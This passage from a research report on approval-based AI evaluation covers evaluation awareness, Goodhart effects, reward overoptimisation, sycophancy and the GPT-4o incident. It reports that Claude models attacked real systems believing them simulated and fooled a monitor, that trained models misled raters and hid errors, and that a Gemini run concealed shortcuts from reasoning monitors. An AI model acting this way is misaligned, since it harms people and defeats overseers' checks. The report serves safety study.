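Models often pick up such clues. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that every model examined represented tests and real use differently somewhere in its internal layers. It is less clear whether this changes what models do. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models changed how often they complied with requests by more than 1% when the apparent oversight changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether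 or not they said they were being tested. But the same paper also describes an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Research so far suggests that models are more sensitive to tests of safety than to tests of ability. If so, this is a smaller problem when a city is testing whether a system can design a pleasant square than when it is testing whether the system would hide a defect.

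The usual worry is that a model will behave better when it recognises a test, but it may also behave worse when it mistakes a real situation for one. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated while it published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.

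A mistaken belief only partly explains this. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more risk of harm but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and, to varying degrees, biased in how they read the evidence. It added that much of their training takes place in simulations, which may incline them to assume they are in one when unsure.

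Anthropic's earlier tests had not included an exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was simulated or real. In the notation of the footbridge example, t(k) = 0 for this type of exercise, so good results on other exercises put no limit on how badly the models might behave in it.

The company then built a simulated version of the incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only when they had written that the situation was fake, which it was. The experiment therefore can't show what they would do if they believed the situation was real. Anthropic says that building alignment tests that represent how a system behaves in use is an open research problem.

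### Choosing inputs that represent use

The most direct remedy is a stratified test, in which the city lists the types of project it expects and decides how many of each to include. If each type's share of the test matches its share in use, the overall approval rate needs no reweighting. Lee recommends broad, open-ended prompts for this purpose, but curated prompts for ranking systems on a small budget, because curated prompts make differences between systems easier to detect.

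Matching the test inputs to each type's share of use leaves very few ratings of rare types. A type that makes up 2% of use would get 20 ratings out of 1,000, and its approval rate would be uncertain by about 20 points either way. If that type is hospital entrances, the city should test more of them than their share and then reweight the results to match actual use. The city still has to know next year's mix of inputs, and it can only include types that somebody thought of.

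Stress tests use deliberately hard cases to find failures that an ordinary sample would miss. A failure rate from a stress test is not a forecast, because it applies only under the conditions that the testers created:

Failures per task in use = share of tasks with those conditions × failure rate under them

The 82% for Mythos 5 would mean failures of this kind in 0.8% of tasks if the conditions arose once in 100 tasks, and in 0.008% if they arose once in 10,000. Anthropic doesn't know how often they arise, and its automated tester was set up to provoke bad behaviour. Similarly, if a city stress-tests the system on steep, awkward sites, it shouldn't conclude that the system usually fails.

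Drexler suggests inviting the public to fool an approval model with odd cases, which would probably turn up some that its developers had missed. But the people who take part in such contests aren't a representative sample of users, so developers can learn little about failure rates in use from the number of successful attempts. Once developers train on those cases, they also need new ones to test whether the model has learned anything beyond them.

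The system can also abstain when an input is unlike anything in the test. If the city sends every footbridge to a human architect, the 85% approval rate applies to the other 80% of commissions. But the city has to recognise unfamiliar commissions, and some are less obvious than a footbridge. The 2023 baseline analysis includes a method for detecting unfamiliar cases, which worked better for responses than for prompts. It also found that approval models' confidence was least trustworthy when responses were only slightly unfamiliar, which may be when a system is least likely to abstain.

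Once the system is in use, the city can have a panel rate a random sample of its real commissions. Apart from chance, the sample will have the same mix of commissions as actual use, and it can include types that nobody anticipated. It can still miss rare problems. If a fault affects 1% of commissions, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing it. The sample also includes only what people still ask for. If planners learn that the system is bad at parks and stop using it for them, its approval rate will rise even though its designs haven't improved.

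Between panels, the city can watch for signs of a shift. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) advises developers to track the spread of scores, the rejection rate, disagreements between checkers, and outputs with unusually high scores but little independent support. These signs can show that something has changed, but people still have to work out what it is.

Reviewing live use also depends on whether the reviewer can recognise a failure. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. The monitor flagged about half of the actions when that reasoning was removed.

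## What happens to approval when a system is optimised to win it?

So far the city has mostly used ratings to judge designs, but it also uses them to choose which design to build. The highest-rated design is probably one that residents overrated.

Suppose an AI system draws n squares for one site and the city builds the one with the highest rating. Each rating is

A = Q + ε

Let quality Q and the error ε be independent, and let both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Quality then accounts for half of the variance in approval, and on average for half of any design's score:

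E[Q | A] = A × V(Q) / [V(Q) + V(ε)] = A / 2

The highest of ten independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54. Approval has a standard deviation of √2, so the best rating out of ten averages 1.54 × √2 = 2.18. Half of that, 1.09, is quality, and the other half is error in the winner's favour. Choosing by ratings still beats picking a design at random, which gives an average quality of 0, but a city that could see quality directly would get 1.54.

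| Designs to choose from | Winner's approval | Winner's quality | Winner's quality if one design in 100 fools the raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| 25 | 2.78 | 1.39 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.00 |

A new panel would reveal the error if it came from individual raters' slips, because it would give the best of ten designs about 1.09 instead of 2.18. If the error came from a bias that all residents share, such as a liking for sunsets, the new panel would give the design 2.18 again.

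If the errors are normally distributed, cost is the city's only reason to stop looking at more designs. Each extra design increases the city's disappointment, but it also raises the quality of the winner.

### Errors with heavier tails

The last column of the table differs only in that one design in 100 contains something that fools the raters, such as a camera angle that makes a cramped square look vast. This boosts the design's rating enormously, and the boost varies so much that it alone decides which of these designs comes top. With ten designs, there is a 10% chance that at least one is of this kind. With 100 the chance is 63%, and with 1,000 it is a near certainty. The winner's quality therefore peaks when the city chooses from between 20 and 25 designs. If the city chooses from 1,000, the winner is on average about as good as a design picked at random.

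Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They assume that errors in the score are independent of quality. Suppose the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. If that tail is sufficiently heavier than the tail of quality, the average quality of outputs above a given score falls back to the average of all outputs as that score rises. If the errors have a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit instead.

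El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where further selection is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. They suggest a rule of thumb for errors with heavier tails than the normal distribution. If ratings have a correlation of ρ with quality, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, that means keeping about the top half. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, which no panel in the earlier sections comes near. The rule is rough, and in one of their examples selection beyond the limit neither helps nor harms.

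These results change if the size of the error depends on quality. In one example from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), low-quality options have the largest errors, and selection drives quality towards its minimum. This happens faster when the errors have a lighter tail, the reverse of what we would expect if errors were independent of quality. Designs may well behave like this, since a bad square has more flaws for a flattering picture to hide.

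To see which kind of error approval models make, Kwa and colleagues had one model score 16,000 chatbot answers. The scores looked roughly normal. Because a sample rarely reaches the extremes, they also searched for the highest-scoring text they could find, but this produced only modest gains. These results are mildly reassuring about this model, although light-tailed scores don't guarantee that errors are independent of quality.

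### Optimising against an approval model

RLHF selects much harder than a city choosing from a folder of drawings, and it selects on the approval model's prediction, Â, rather than on approval itself. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised a language model against each one, and scored the results with the gold model. The smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell, which they call overoptimisation.

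To measure the amount of optimisation, they used d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the system's answers before and after. When a developer simply picks the best-rated of n answers, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, and the gold score follows

R = d(α − βd)

Here α is the initial rate of improvement, and β measures how quickly the reward model's mistakes reduce it. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the second d.

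The formula suggests that picking the best of n answers seldom does worse than no selection at all. If the score peaked at n = 100, it would take about five million answers to lose the whole gain, because d grows so slowly with n. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the original system, so losing the whole gain is a more realistic danger there.

Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline. A common safeguard, which penalises the system for moving away from its original answers, worked no better than stopping the training early. Kwa and colleagues explain how such a penalty can fail completely when errors in the scores have heavy tails. A system can behave normally almost all the time and very occasionally produce an answer with an extremely high score. Its average score is then high although it has barely moved away from its original answers, and its answers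 are no better than before.

In this report's notation, the gold model supplies A and the small one supplies Â, so Gao and colleagues measured how far Â rises above A. They acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the other gap, between what raters choose and what people want.

Later work has found the same rise and fall with other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model to exploit, and found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted them too. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a proof that the pattern is inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among a system's answers.

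Developers can collect new ratings during training and refit the reward model, but each additional round helps less. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of optimisation into k rounds adds βd log k to the final score. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from four to eight.

More ratings also bring diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. As in the table above, this is because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so a developer can't do better than picking the best of 2M, and the highest of 2M normal draws grows like √(2 ln 2M). Increasing the gain by about 41% requires squaring the number of comparisons, for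 example from a thousand to a million.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When the gold model's choices contained no noise, their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak score. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the square root in the formula is less certain than the slow growth it predicts. Their theory also implies that the number of answers to choose from should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons relevant to the prompt, and that a developer who optimises harder than this risks overoptimisation. Neither this experiment nor Gao's used human raters.

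### Raters who see only part of the work

A perfect approval model would close the gap between A and Â, but training would then directly reward outputs that exploit the raters' own mistakes. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when raters see only part of what a system did. In its main example, an AI assistant installs software on someone's computer and can keep error messages out of the log that the rater reads.

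Some invented values make the problem concrete. Suppose the installation succeeds 60% of the time. A success is worth 1, a failure that appears in the log is worth −1, and a hidden failure is worth −2, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. Not trying is worth 0. Then

Reporting errors = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2

Hiding errors = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2

After a hidden failure, the log looks exactly as it would if the assistant had never tried. Let p be the probability that the rater gives to a hidden failure when she sees such a log. She values the log at −2p, so from where she sits

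Hiding errors = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2p) = 0.6 − 0.8p

This beats reporting errors whenever p is below a half. If she puts p at 10%, hiding errors appears to be worth 0.52, and training on her ratings teaches the assistant to hide its errors. This happens even when she is careful and consistent, if she is too trusting.

Lang and colleagues prove that training on approval always causes a problem of this type if the behaviour that looks best isn't the best. The argument is short. Compare the best behaviour with the one that training produces:

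A(trained) > A(best)

Q(trained) < Q(best)

so A(trained) − Q(trained) > A(best) − Q(best)

The difference A − Q is the average amount by which raters overestimate the system, minus the average amount by which they underestimate it. It grows only if raters overestimate more or underestimate less. Lang and colleagues call a harmful increase in overestimation "deceptive inflation", and the hidden errors are an example. Underestimating less is harmful when the system achieves it by wasting effort on proving that its work is good, which they call "overjustification". They compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan next week's. In the city's case, the system might give residents many wind calculations that they never wanted to read.

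The proof assumes unlimited ratings and a rater whose choices follow consistently from her beliefs. Real raters are less consistent, and Lang and colleagues expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice.

One possible remedy is to account for the rater's blind spots in training, so that the system learns what she would want if she could see everything. In four small simulated cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour. This version found it in three and failed in the fourth, where the rater's choices could not reveal what she wanted. If two outcomes always look the same to her, her choices depend only on the average value she imagines for them, and even unlimited ratings can't separate the two. In Lang and colleagues' example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant switched off the error messages, so the ratings can't show that she objects to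 switching them off.

### When training increases sycophancy

Raters can also prefer a wrong answer even when they can see all of it. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users even when they are mistaken. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains when training on approval makes sycophancy worse.

They start from the ideal result of RLHF, in which each possible answer y has the probability

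new probability = old probability × e^(βr(y)) / Z

Here r(y) is the answer's reward, and β is now the strength of optimisation. Z is the average of e^(βr) over the original system's answers, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore reweights the answers that the system already gives. Suppose a user states a false belief and the original system agrees with a probability of s. If agreeing answers have an average weight of w₁ and correcting answers an average weight of w₀, the probability of agreement changes by

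s(1 − s)(w₁ − w₀) / Z

If s is 30%, w₁ is 1.5 and w₀ is 1, then Z is 1.15 and agreement rises from 30% to 39%. If the system almost never agreed with the false belief before training, s(1 − s) is close to zero and training has little agreement to amplify.

When optimisation is weak, whether the system agrees more or less often depends only on whether agreeing answers get a higher reward on average, which in turn depends on the raters. Shapira and colleagues take every pairing of an agreeing answer with a correcting one and average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the reward model can represent the raters' preferences exactly, it gives agreeing answers a higher reward on average if and only if the mean log-odds is positive.

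The average can differ from a simple count of which answers win. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairings out of ten, but prefer the correction 99% of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds are

[9 × ln(0.6/0.4) + ln(0.01/0.99)] / 10 ≈ −0.09

so weak optimisation would reduce sycophancy, even though agreement is the favourite in nine pairings. Strong optimisation can reverse this, because e^(βr) gives more and more of the weight to the few answers with the highest rewards. A handful of very charming agreeing answers may then outweigh everything else.

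Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions from SycophancyEval in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they had a language model produce 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with the reward models. Corrections got the higher average score on most questions, but agreement did on roughly 30% to 40%. When they chose the best-scoring of n answers, sycophancy increased with n on the questions where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the rest.

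The mathematics also yields a correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty that divides the weight of agreeing answers by 1.5 would bring agreement back to 30%. But a developer can apply the penalty only after working out which beliefs are false and which answers endorse them, which is feasible for trivia questions but much harder when a planner says that her square will be popular.

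Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who asks the question also rates the answer, because someone with a mistaken belief is likely to reward agreement with it. The conjecture would apply to any chatbot that learns from its users' reactions.

### An experiment with human raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested these concerns on people. They chose two tasks with known answers so they could measure quality and approval separately. In the reading task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every test in the benchmark.

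For the reading task, they trained the model twice, once with a reward model built on people's judgements of such arguments and once with one built on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, a pilot study had shown that people usually check a program with a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. They then hired 35 experienced readers and ten students with programming experience to judge the model's answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after training. The raters did not know which were which. They had three minutes for an answer about a story and ten for a program, and earned more if they judged correctly.

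| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements by raters | Wrong answers that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. Approval of wrong answers rose by about 24 points on the reading task and 18 on programming. This comparison uses only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise wasn't just due to a different mix of right and wrong answers.

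Raters spent at least as long on the outputs after the models' training as before, but the outputs had become harder to judge. Raters used their full three minutes on the reading task both times, and their average on programming rose slightly, from 540 seconds to 558. After training, the reading model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. The programs became harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them.

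When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the model improved at the task and misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

Three minutes is very little time to check a claim about a story of several thousand words. Raters misjudged more than 40% of the reading answers even before training, when guessing would have misjudged 50%. The experiment shows what happens when raters are hurried, as many real raters are.

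### The failed replication

Wen and colleagues say that the effect arose from ordinary training practice, not from an attempt to produce a misleading model. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute this after examining the code. The training program cut each story so short that, by their estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward model received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. In their reproduction, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

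They then repeated the training that used Chatbot Arena votes, this time giving both models the full story. They also replaced the language model with a newer one that could handle the length and reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original training.

The newer model accounts for part of the difference. When Chandna and colleagues cut the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to be right, but doesn't fully explain why the original model got slightly worse.

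In their reply, Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three settings and had no human raters, so nobody knows whether the corrected model's remaining mistakes are more convincing than before. Even if they are, the gain in accuracy could matter more. Suppose raters approved 47% of wrong answers before training and 70% afterwards, as in the original study. With accuracy rising from 49% to 72%, the share of all answers that are both wrong and approved would fall from 24% to 20%.

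On programming, the reply found that the training had cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solution length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. It did not test whether fixing this changes the result.

The measurements on people still stand. Raters who tried hard, and were paid to be right, approved many more wrong answers after the model was trained than before. Chandna and colleagues also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. But the study can no longer be used to estimate how large the effect is in well-run training, at least for the reading task. The study's first author told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information was deliberate, because human judges in earlier research had not seen whole stories either, but the published paper doesn't mention it.

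In light of Lang's theorem, the flaw makes the reading experiment informative in a different way, because a reward model that can't see the story is an extreme case of a rater who sees only part of the work. Training against that model produced persuasive arguments, while training with the full story produced right answers. A developer can fix the problem when the missing information is a story stored in a file, but residents who judge a canopy from drawings are missing information about the wind, and no file exists that would supply it.

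### What happened at OpenAI and Google

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it within days. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

On 2 May, OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the effect of the new reward from that of the other changes.

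Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, whose ratings and usage suggested that they liked it. The company's standard automated tests also looked good. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before release said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. No test measured sycophancy directly. OpenAI had to choose between releasing an update that users seemed to like and holding it back because of the testers' vague unease. It released the update and later said this was the wrong decision.

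The user test probably measured approval accurately. People did like the update, and a larger sample would have confirmed that more precisely. But OpenAI treated good evidence about A as evidence about Q. The experts had noticed something about Q but couldn't quantify it. OpenAI has since said it will block a release on such grounds even when user tests look good. One case can't show how often that policy will be right, because the public doesn't hear about the times when testers felt uneasy and nothing was wrong.

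Google's case comes from a small training run that was not part of any production model. The system sometimes took shortcuts that earned reward without doing the task properly. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch behaviour like this. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally acting on this written reasoning as well.

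Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the system's reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the system took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions.

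If the 26% increase applies to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start, and the unmentioned ones rose from 11 to 46. Google could discover this because it could compare the solutions with the reasoning. Dragan and Popa cite this as an example of why the company does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

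## Can people judge a design before it is carried out?

Every rating of an unbuilt design is partly a forecast, because people have to imagine what the result would be like. When residents rate a proposed public square in a sandbox, a bad design can't harm the city because nobody builds it. But the residents also miss the evidence that would show it is bad. They can't feel the wind, hear the market at six in the morning, or discover that their neighbours never come.

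As the windy canopy showed, residents can know exactly what they like and still expect far too much of a design. To measure how accurate such forecasts are, somebody has to collect ratings of some designs, carry the designs out, and collect ratings again. This would be very expensive for squares and less so, though still expensive, for research ideas. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, describes the value of research ideas as "only weakly observable" when somebody proposes them.

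### 43 ideas, before and after

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, began with ideas that experts had already rated without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. The AI's ideas had scored higher than the human ones on every measure. The AI system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. All the ideas were new ways of prompting language models, and small enough to try within three months.

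Si and colleagues then gave 43 researchers one idea each, chosen at random within their preferred topics. Nineteen got a human idea and 24 got an AI idea. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their idea and writing a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the method. Afterwards, 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the results.

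| Score out of 10 | AI ideas | Change | Human ideas | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. Comparing the drops makes sense because reviewers may mark finished papers harder than proposals. That would lower both groups' scores, and it may explain why even the human ideas lost 0.63 points overall.

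It is safer to conclude that the AI ideas lost their lead than that the human ideas ended up better. The human ideas had higher final scores on every measure, but none of the differences was significant when each idea counted once. Some are significant if all 181 reviews are treated as independent, but they aren't independent because four or five reviewers read each paper.

Early scores also poorly predicted which ideas within each group would do well. The correlations between scores before and after the ideas were carried out ranged from −0.32, for the excitement of AI ideas, to 0.21, for the excitement of human ones. With so few ideas, none of these correlations differs reliably from zero, but early scores could still be moderately useful predictors. For example, the correlation for the effectiveness of AI ideas was 0.17, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.25 to 0.54.

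The researchers with AI ideas spent an average of 94 hours on them, compared with 113 for the other group. This might have hurt their results, although reviewers found both groups' papers equally faithful to the original ideas and their code equally good. AI models have also improved a lot since 2024, so the study is weak evidence about the ideas they produce now. Its evidence about reviewers should stay relevant for longer, because people still have to imagine a proposal's results in much the same way.

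### Why the first reviewers missed the faults

Si and colleagues compared reviews written before and after the ideas were carried out. The earlier reviewers often assumed that the method would work. One said that an idea would be exciting enough to publish "if the experiments show significant improvements". Another called the outcome "pretty hard to predict", then described how good the paper would be if the method worked.

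These reviewers rated a favourable result without accounting for how likely it was. Suppose an idea deserves an 8 if it works and a 3 if it fails, and has a 20% chance of working. Its expected score is 4, but a reviewer who assumes success gives it an 8. Scoring this way favours ambitious proposals and may explain part of the AI ideas' early lead.

People found other faults only when they tried to follow the instructions. One AI idea called for a dataset that didn't exist, and another named two datasets that lacked the information it needed. Once reviewers saw results, they also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and high computing costs, which they had hardly mentioned before.

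Six of the AI ideas also included evaluations by people, which Si and colleagues replaced with automatic ones to save time and money. In one case, a planned study with native speakers of several languages had been a major reason for the idea's high excitement scores. These changes explain only a little of the gap, though, because the conclusions stayed the same when the researchers left out all six ideas.

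A proposal can also be too vague to have a single outcome. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026) examines research proposals that leave parts of the method open, so that two working programs can follow the same text but test different methods. A reviewer who judges such a proposal before it is carried out rates whichever version she imagines. Si and colleagues had to drop one project because the proposal left the researcher to invent the method.

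Reviewers might do better with a narrower question, such as which of two ideas will score higher on a set of benchmarks. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 specialists this question, using 45 pairs of ideas whose results were already known. Five specialists judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs, or 48.9%. With so few pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 34% to 63%, but even the top of that range is only modestly better than guessing. Keeping only the best specialist on each topic raises the figure to 60%, which overstates their skill because the researchers picked the best after seeing the answers.

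Individual specialists agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time. But each person's vote is part of the majority, so five people voting by coin toss would agree with it 69% of the time. The agreement figure alone could easily have led someone to mistake this panel for a competent one.

The written ideas did contain clues about which would win. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs, and it then got 29 of the 45 right, and 77% of a full test set of 1,585. Its accuracy was about the same whether the newer idea had won or lost, which suggests it hadn't just learned to pick the newer idea, though new methods usually win in the published papers these pairs come from. It also scored 63.6% on a small set of unpublished projects. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) has since assembled 11,488 pairs from 724 benchmark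 leaderboards for training smaller models. Most human experts never get such practice, since they seldom learn what would have happened to the ideas they turned down.

### Showing raters the outcome first

If people forecast badly, evaluators could avoid asking them to forecast. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *RLHS* that evaluators simulate the results of an AI system's advice and ask for a rating only after the person has seen them.

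They distinguish two values. The foresight value of a conversation is the benefit that a person expects from it, given what she now believes. The hindsight value is the benefit expected by a world model, a program that predicts outcomes and that developers can keep from seeing the conversation. In simplified notation, let s be a possible state of the world, m the system's message, b the person's probabilities and W the world model's:

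Foresight value = Σ b(s | m) × U(s, m)

Hindsight value = Σ W(s) × U(s, m)

U(s, m) is how well things turn out if she acts on message m in state s. The message affects what she does in both formulas, but it affects the probabilities only in the first. A system rewarded according to foresight ratings can therefore increase its reward by making her too optimistic.

Suppose a customer needs an 8K television and the shop has none. Buying a suitable set at the lowest price is worth 1, buying nothing is worth 0, and buying an unsuitable set is worth −1. A chatbot falsely tells her that one set has 8K resolution, and she is 90% sure that this is true. The foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the hindsight value is −1. If the chatbot tells the truth, she buys nothing and both values are 0. Training on foresight ratings would therefore reward the lie, while training on hindsight ratings would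 reward the truth.

Liang and colleagues tested this with simulated customers. A small language model advised on products whose true features only it could see, and a larger one played the customers and rated the advice. When the adviser trained on ratings given right after the conversation, satisfaction rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility, scored roughly as in the television example, fell to −0.71. Since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71% of these customers bought something that didn't meet their needs. When the adviser trained on ratings given after customers learned whether the product met their needs, satisfaction was only 0.41, but utility was 0.18. The pattern was similar for advice on restaurants and online courses.

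They then had 200 people use two advisers, one trained each way, in ten shopping scenarios.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings in the first row were too similar to reveal the large difference in how well the advisers served people. The study can't show how strongly real customers would react, because the participants did not spend their own money and the researchers told them what they needed.

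During training, both the raters and the outcomes were simulated. Liang and colleagues argue that mistakes in the world model do less damage than mistakes in a person's forecast, because the world model's mistakes don't depend on what the adviser says, so the adviser can't gain by distorting the prediction. When they used the small adviser's underlying model as the world model, the predictions were less accurate, but utility was still 0.12.

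This argument works well for a shop, where the televisions exist before the adviser gives any advice. But a system that designs squares chooses what the world model has to predict. If the simulation leaves out wind, the system can get high hindsight ratings for squares that would be pleasant only without wind. Optimisation would then exploit the simulator's errors much as it exploits a reward model's.

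The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N steps changes the difference in value between two systems by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × R / (1 − γ)

R is the range of possible rewards in one step, and γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. For shopping, one step captures nearly everything that matters. If the city gives each year of a square's life 95% of the weight of the year before, simulating ten years would still miss 60% of the possible difference.

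### Advice that gains nothing from being accepted

Drexler instead changes what the system is optimised to achieve. Let q be the probability that a client accepts the advice, and V the value of the results if she does. Rejected advice counts as worth 0.

Optimised for results: q × V

Optimised for results if the client accepts: V

Suppose a plan is worth 10. An honest description gives it a 40% chance of acceptance, and an exaggerated one gives it 90%. Under the first objective, exaggeration raises the score from 4 to 9. Under the second, the score is 10 either way, so the objective does not reward exaggeration. Drexler adds that such a system could offer several plans with different costs, benefits and risks, and leave the client to weigh them.

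The algebra is correct as long as the wording of the advice doesn't change V. But wording can affect which clients accept, not just how many. Suppose half of all cities would build a plan well, making it worth 10, and half would build it badly, making it worth 2. If every city accepts, the average is 6. If a frightening passage about maintenance puts off the cities that would build it badly, the average among those that accept is 10. A system scored on accepted advice would learn to discourage clients likely to get poor results. Developers can prevent this by scoring each plan as if every client had accepted it, but then they need to predict the results of plans that nobody carried out.

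The score also has to come from something the advice can't influence. If V is the client's satisfaction a year later, a flattering description may still affect how she sees the finished square. If developers train the system's cost and benefit estimates on how convincing people find them, they bring back the incentive to persuade. The estimates can still be inaccurate when the system has no motive to mislead her, and Drexler accepts that the client depends on their quality.

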